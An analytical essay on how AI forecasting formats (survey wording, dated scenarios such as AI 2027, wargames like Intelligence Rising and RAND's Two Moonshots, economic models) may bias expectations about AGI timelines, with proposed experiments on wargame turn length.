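Narayanan and Kapoor's most important agreement with the *AI 2027* group concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, both groups broadly expect AI to behave like a normal technology and spread gradually, as industries come to trust it and build what they need to use it. The *AI 2027* group adds that this might stop being true somewhat before strong AGI arrives. Both groups also agree that if companies develop and deploy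 strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed.

They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would look basically the same at the start of that year as it did in 2025. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. This was a close call for *AI 2027*'s authors, whose median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kokotajlo now expects AI research to be automated earlier than he did then.

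At a constant *k* of 0.38, 90% of American firms would be using AI by about 2035. But both groups expect adoption to be gradual for the first few years, so neither would have to change its mind if the Census figure kept rising by half a point a month until 2029. They disagree about whether adoption will still follow the curve after that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the *AI 2027* team about whether anyone should try to describe the future. When the team asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, they decline to write a scenario. They think people and institutions could still choose very different futures, and that dated scenarios make sense only to those who already expect superintelligence. They have a point about how such scenarios have fared. By their account, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was eerily accurate about the technology but wrong about its effects on society, and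 he conceded the error.

Without dates, however, a forecast of "decades" is hard to test, because no single year of fast progress can contradict it. The two groups have been working together on measurements that could show early which future is coming. Both also think governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company, which surveys of how many firms use AI would not detect.

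## Whether the format biases each community

Some AI-safety forecasters write monthly scenarios in which AI takes off within a year, while some students of adoption fit curves that need a decade to reach most firms. It is tempting to conclude that the formats have made one community expect too much speed and the other too little. For that to be right, four claims have to hold:

1. The format changes the answers people give.
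2. The communities use different formats.
3. The formats shape people's beliefs and don't merely express them.
4. Audiences take the pace for a result.

Experiments support the claim that format changes answers. Researchers have tested the other claims much less, and one of them, that the communities use different formats, is at best half true.

### The same question in two forms

The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading AI venues. A random half of them saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until a milestone would become that likely. The other half saw three dates, usually 10,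 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that AI would have reached the milestone by each.

One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave years predicted a 50% chance of reaching it within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities predicted a 50% chance within 34 years.

The previous year's survey had produced the same gap. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 29 years for people who supplied years and 46 for those who supplied probabilities. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier. Changing the form of the question made a larger difference, 17 years. Grace and her co-authors don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

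Scenario designers make a similar choice. The Government Office for Science fixed the year 2030 and considered what AI might be able to do by then, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland fixed their milestones and estimated when AI would reach them. Nobody seems to have checked whether the survey effect also applies to scenarios, but if it does, experts will describe slower progress when they work towards a fixed year than when they date a list of milestones.

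The gap is larger when AI Impacts asks about jobs. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task, and others when they would be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which put the 50% date for occupations 122 years away. The latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces it, and a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives its dates.

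| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations surprising, but they do not attribute all of it to wording, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

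Another difference is that, before answering about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles and led them to give later dates. If so, detail doesn't always make fast progress seem more likely. A scenario writer might come to expect an early takeoff after working out each month of a successful research programme, but a late one after working out how a hospital would replace its surgeons.

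The results also depend on the method of analysis. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 41% within 50. These answers don't include a 50% date, so the analyst has to extend the curve. The 50% date is 66 years away if the yearly chance stays constant, but 82 years away if it halves after year 50. The 2116 date for occupations was 93 years away at the time of the survey, well beyond the latest year mentioned in most of the probability questions.

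Wording doesn't always have much effect. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers worried that the framing of the questions, and AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to the effective altruism movement, had biased the survey towards alarm. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four different questions about outcomes like human extinction produced similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The difference between 5% and 10% would change few people's view of the risk, whereas a change from 2047 to 2116 moves the forecast from a respondent's own career to their grandchildren's.

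### Categories and stories

Psychologists have studied two other effects that could matter for scenarios, though not with questions about AGI. One comes from how the possible answers are divided into categories. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) asked people to divide probability among a set of possibilities, and found that people gave one part of the range more total probability when it was split into more categories. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

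The way a set of scenarios is divided into categories can affect how likely each outcome seems. If a government department reads one scenario about slow progress and four about various kinds of takeoff, its officials may think takeoff is likely, even if each scenario carries a note that it has no probability attached.

The other effect is that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. The effect worked for both candidates, so by itself it gives no reason to think that scenarios favour fast progress. Imagining "The Plateau", the Centre for Future Generations' slow scenario, should make a plateau seem more plausible too.

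Detail can have a similar effect. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the break would occur. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

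*AI 2027* includes many such reasons, among them a theft, a race with China and a president who wants to win it. Readers might therefore give the whole story a higher probability than they would have given superintelligence by December 2027 if asked about that alone. A slow scenario with a detailed account of a funding collapse could mislead them just as easily, so any bias towards speed has to come from readers seeing more fast scenarios than slow ones. That may happen because fast takeoffs are easier to write month by month.

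### Three pictures of 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, combines categories with short stories in its monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public. The survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes a question that presents slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, each as a paragraph about what AI can do.

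Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* summarises two of these from a related study by FRI, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Under moderate progress, AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories, write high-quality novels and finish complex projects with supervision. Under rapid progress, it can do years of research in days, produce work good enough for a Grammy or a Pulitzer, and act as independently as a chief executive. The 69 economists in the study gave moderate progress an average probability of 47% and rapid progress 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress.

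The moderate and rapid descriptions are far apart. Two years of research in a week would be about 100 times normal speed. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, a company with superhuman AI researchers has a progress multiplier of only 25, so the same work would take it about a month. A respondent who expected exactly that in 2030 would have to decide which description was closer, and might well choose "moderate" even though they expected an intelligence explosion to be under way.

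The descriptions also combine abilities that might not arrive together. AI could speed up research a hundredfold and still write poor novels. A single scale from slow to rapid may be a reasonable simplification for an economist interested in jobs, but the speed of AI research matters far more than novels to anybody studying takeoff, and they can't isolate it from an answer about all the abilities at once.

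If Fox and Clemen are right, the number of scenarios also affects the answers. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 15% chance of progress faster than moderate, but shifts their answer a third of the way towards giving every scenario an equal probability. With three scenarios, the answer is 21%. If FRI split the rapid scenario into "rapid" and "extreme", the same panelist, with the same belief, would give the two of them 27% together.

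FRI's own panelists also answered a less direct question, predicting what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but thinks a quarter of the panel will disagree, will answer 25%. So will an expert who sees a 25% chance of progress so fast that everybody will call it rapid. The survey answers don't distinguish between these two views, which have very different implications for planning.

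The fixed year creates another problem, because a panelist who expects rapid progress in 2032 has to choose a slower scenario for 2030. FRI has since dealt with this by also asking about timelines for the rapid scenario in its survey of April and May 2026, which *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* summarises.

### Fast and slow examples in every community

AI-safety forecasters, national-security analysts and economists have each produced both fast and slow scenarios. If each community had its own format and each format its own pace, the forecasters would always produce fast scenarios, the analysts slower ones tied to budgets, and the economists the slowest.

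| Community | A slow example | A fast example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-safety forecasters | *Intelligence Rising*, with two-year turns and eight to 12 years to the most advanced AI | *AI 2027*, with superintelligence nine months after the superhuman coder |
| National-security analysts | Plans that describe AI once per annual budget | RAND's Two Moonshots, with AGI promised within 12 months |
| Economists | Adoption curves that take about a decade | A growth model in which output rises by 15% a year by 2030 |

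*Intelligence Rising* belongs to the AI-safety community. Its designers worked at existential-risk research centres, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that all five games they ran at conferences were at effective altruism meetings. Yet its timetable is much slower than that of RAND's national-security exercise.

The growth model comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper uses standard economic tools, including production functions, wages and a labour market in which displaced workers have to search for new jobs. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. An economic model gives slow growth if its assumptions are slow, but the format doesn't require economists to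 choose slow assumptions.

The communities differ in which part of the process they describe in detail. The AI Futures Project follows a company's research month by month and leaves courts and elections mostly in the background. RAND follows one committee through two meetings. An adoption curve follows firms and treats AI as unchanging. Each community may well underestimate how much could happen in the parts it leaves out. Forecasters who have never modelled a procurement office can easily overlook that a contract might take a year to sign. Economists who have never modelled a training run may not consider that the product might be obsolete by the time it is signed.

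### Whether people choose a format to suit their view

Even a perfect match between the format a community uses and the pace it expects wouldn't show that the format caused the expectation. People who already expect a fast takeoff have good reason to write about it month by month, while people who expect decades of gradual change have no reason to give a single month its own chapter.

Most of the difference between forecasters who write scenarios and those who don't can come from who chooses to write them. Suppose half of all forecasters give a fast takeoff a 70% chance and the other half 20%. If four-fifths of the first group and one-fifth of the second write monthly scenarios, the writers will start with an average estimate of 60% and the non-writers with 30%. If writing a scenario then raises a person's estimate by five points, the gap between writers and non-writers will be 35 points,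 only five of them due to the format.

Several of the people involved have said they chose the format or its pace for a purpose, so in these cases their views came before that choice. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* set a fast timeline partly to make players take fast progress seriously, and RAND wanted officials to rehearse a crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid dated scenarios because they don't share the expectation of superintelligence that those scenarios are based on.

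Another way to separate belief from format is to ask different groups the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed American adults and Anthropic employees this way. 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

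A gap of 52 points remained here, though most of it should have disappeared if the disagreement came from the way people ask the question. Experience with AI is a likelier cause. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the employees and 26% of the adults said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. The employees also have a financial interest in fast progress, and many joined an AI company because they expected it.

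Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to disagree much more about how capable AI will be than about the consequences of a given level of capability.

FRI's panel, in which experts and members of the public answer the same questions, shows a similar pattern. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

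None of this rules out an earlier influence. An Anthropic employee who read *AI 2027* before joining the company would already have been affected by it when surveyed. A better test would be whether people who work with fast scenarios make forecasts that turn out to be too fast. A survey in which 413 people predicted AI progress in 2025 provides a little evidence on this. Its questions suited the purpose fairly well, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the survey helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities.

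AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives results for three of its staff. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, all in the top tenth. They did especially well on a cybersecurity test, where AI advanced faster than the other forecasters had expected, and on public interest in AI, which grew more slowly than the others expected. People who assumed that everything would speed up would have got the question on public interest wrong.

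However, each of the three did worst, relative to other forecasters, on a question where he expected too much progress. For Vollmer it was a test of fixing software bugs, and for Kokotajlo and Larsen a test of AI research engineering. This might reflect a bias towards fast research, or just chance. The results include only staff who agreed to be named with their forecasts, and people with poor scores may have been less willing to agree. One year of benchmark scores also can't show who is right about a takeoff that hasn't started.

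The clearest sign that formats can shape beliefs comes from the AI Futures Project. When its forecasters replaced their timelines model in December 2025, they said the changes to the model had affected their views more than eight months of new evidence had. The same forecasters used both models, so a difference in who chose which format can't explain the shift. But this isn't a clean test of bias. They replaced the old model partly because they no longer believed some of its assumptions, and forecasters can have good reasons to change their minds after working on a model, such as finding an error in the code.

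Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who ran *Intelligence Rising* games for four years, write that they also became much more worried about a race, and especially a war, over AI. They say the game gave them a "more visceral" experience of fast progress, which they sometimes found hard to reconcile with daily life. It affected them this way even though they knew they had invented its pace. But AI also advanced quickly over those years, from 2020 to 2024, so they would probably have become more concerned without the game.

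The communities probably differ more because people choose formats that fit their existing views than because the formats change those views. When a survey asked the communities identical questions, their answers still differed very widely. There are few cases where a format seems to have changed forecasts, and those have other explanations. Nobody has randomly assigned forecasters to formats, so the size of the effect is unknown.

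### What audiences take away

The pace of a forecast or wargame is most likely to mislead people who never saw its settings, such as newspaper readers and officials who read a two-page summary of a game they didn't attend.

A question's format can be lost when its results are reported, as happened with FRI's panel. FRI's report at first presented the 23% for rapid progress as an ordinary probability. FRI reworded the passage to match the question after criticism, in which the blogger titotal seems to have played an important part, as a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* describes. FRI had designed the question and still lost track of its form when writing up the answers, so journalists and officials will probably sometimes do the same.

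Headlines often omit conditions too. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, writes that "under the fastest scenarios" AI could raise growth to levels not seen since the Second World War, but the headline leaves out the scenarios. The omission is only slightly misleading about jobs, because Futurism reports that the median economist expected a smaller share of people in the labour force even without assuming rapid progress. Some newspapers were more careless with *AI 2027* and reported its authors' later forecasts as a new date for the end of the world.

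These examples show that retellings can leave out the conditions behind a pace, but they don't show what readers came to believe. Some readers, including titotal on two occasions and the critics of AI Impacts, noticed the formats and objected to them. Others might see a headline about superintelligence in 2027 and dismiss it without changing their views on AI.

There is even less evidence about players. In the title of his essay about the AI Futures exercise, Adler says the game changed how he thinks about AI risk, but he treats the speed of AI as a premise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention evaluations of how *Intelligence Rising* affects its players, but these were still unpublished when they wrote. Such evaluations will have to account for how the facilitators find players, because players who say after a game that they expect fast progress may have expected it beforehand. Most players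 came by word of mouth, from groups already interested in AI strategy, and 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain.

The published reports record officials' recommendations but not their beliefs. A participant in Two Moonshots who advised the president to bypass normal procedures had to take the 12-month deadline seriously for two hours, but may have gone back to work expecting AGI in 2045. To find out whether the exercise changed participants' forecasts, RAND would need to ask them for a date before the exercise, afterwards, and again a few months later. It could also ask, "What evidence did the exercise give you that AI will advance this fast?" The right answer is "none", because the pace was an input to the exercise, and any other answer would suggest that the participant had mistaken it for a result.

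### An experiment on turn length

No published experiment appears to have varied the turn length of an AGI wargame while keeping the rest of the game the same. Such an experiment is awkward to design because changing the turn length also changes either the progress per turn or the pace, and these two options test different things.

An experiment could test whether the calendar alone affects players' beliefs by keeping the progress per turn the same. Half of the groups would play a game with four milestones in which each turn represents two years, and the other half would play the same game with turns that represent three months. Both would have the same briefing, number of actions and half-hour rounds. Before and after the game, every player would privately estimate how long the real world will take to get from an AI that can replace a junior programmer to superintelligence. If players of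 the three-month version shortened their estimates more, the difference in simulated time would be responsible, since neither game contains any evidence about the real pace.

The facilitators would know which version they were running and could unintentionally bias the game. To limit this, the designers could write down beforehand how long it takes to pass a law, build a chip factory or sign a treaty, and use the same times in both versions. A factory that takes two years to build would then open after one turn in the slow game and not at all in the fast one, and that difference would come from the turn length rather than the facilitator's judgment.

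Players in the same game influence one another, so the experimenter has to count games, not people. Suppose the change in players' average estimate of the chance of a takeoff within a year has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the versions, the experimenter would need about 16 games of each, or 32 in total. At *Intelligence Rising*'s rate of about 11 games a year, this would take nearly three years. RAND ran 52 exercises in about a year, so it could finish in a little over seven months. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many games.

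The same games could test whether a warning helps. Just before the final questionnaire, a randomly chosen half of the players in each game would read a note explaining that the designer had picked the turn length for convenience. If the note returned their estimates to their starting values, a good debrief would be an easy remedy. If it didn't, the designers of *Intelligence Rising*, who warned players about the fast timeline in every debrief, would have less reason to rely on that warning.

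The other option is to keep AI's pace the same and change how often players act. The AI Futures exercise suits this because its AI follows a timetable regardless of round length. The experiment would show whether governments in the game fail because AI is fast or because the rules give them so few chances to act. Designers could use an "alternative conditions" game, in which they vary the players' circumstances to see how their decisions change. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the wargame researcher Elizabeth Bartels for this type of game.

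Readers would be much cheaper to study than players. A researcher could write a short scenario with four milestones, date them from 2027 to 2028 for one randomly chosen group and from 2027 to 2035 for another, and ask both groups when they actually expect the last one. An online survey company could recruit a few thousand people in days. The result would apply only to written scenarios, not to games, where players spend hours acting as if the dates were true.

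### Leaving the pace open

Designers could vary the turn length without waiting for these experiments, which is one way to stop it from becoming a forecast. In the four-milestone game, the players could choose their actions first, and the facilitator could then roll a die to find out how long the turn had lasted: three months on a one or two, a year on a three or four, and two years on a five or six. The average game would cover four years and four months, but the passage to superintelligence could take anywhere from one to eight years.

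Players in this game can't plan around a known deadline. A government that starts a two-year programme has only a one-in-three chance of finishing it before the next milestone, so it may want to use its other action on something that works within three months. This rewards plans that work at several speeds, which most planners say they want from scenarios. But a single game would have only one sequence of dice rolls, and players might remember it as the likely course of AI. The die also reflects a forecast, because somebody had to decide that three months was as likely as two years.

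With event-driven turns, the facilitator keeps a separate calendar for each process and moves the clock to the next event, such as a new model, an election or a factory opening. Suppose play starts in January 2027 and AI reaches a milestone every five months. The fourth arrives in September 2028, before that November's presidential election. If each milestone takes 15 months instead, only the first comes before that election, the third comes just before the 2030 midterms, and the fourth arrives in January 2032. The designer can switch between these games by changing only the number of months per milestone, while the elections keep their legal dates.

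This method is the best for showing how AI and institutions would interact, because a turn no longer has to be both a unit of research and a unit of politics. The facilitator has more work, though, keeping several calendars and deciding how events on one affect the others. If the American team blocks chip exports, for example, the facilitator has to move the Chinese company's next milestone. The length of a session also becomes hard to predict. If AI progresses slowly, the game could include dozens of elections, budgets and court rulings, and a facilitator with four hours will have to skip most of them.

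The simplest practice is to run the same scenario at several speeds and publish the results together. Korinek and colleagues do this with their economic model, which traces the effects of modest, substantial and extreme change to 2030. Under modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. Under extreme change, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. The equations describing the economy are the same in each case, so readers can see that the difference comes from the assumed path of AI. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults and found that the median answers fitted the substantial scenario. This gives the three speeds some connection to what people expect, without treating any of them as correct.

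Survey researchers can do the same by asking the question in both forms and reporting both answers. "Between 17 and 34 years, depending on how we asked" works less well as a headline than a single date, but it shows readers how much the estimate depends on the form of the question.

Testing several speeds in a game requires several sessions. RAND could have split its six sessions of Two Moonshots evenly among deadlines of 12 months, five years and ten years. Two sessions per deadline are too few for statistics, but they might have been enough to show which advice depended on the deadline. If all six groups had asked for better intelligence about foreign AI programmes, but only the groups with the 12-month deadline had wanted to bypass normal procedures, an official who doubted that deadline would have known to keep the first recommendation.
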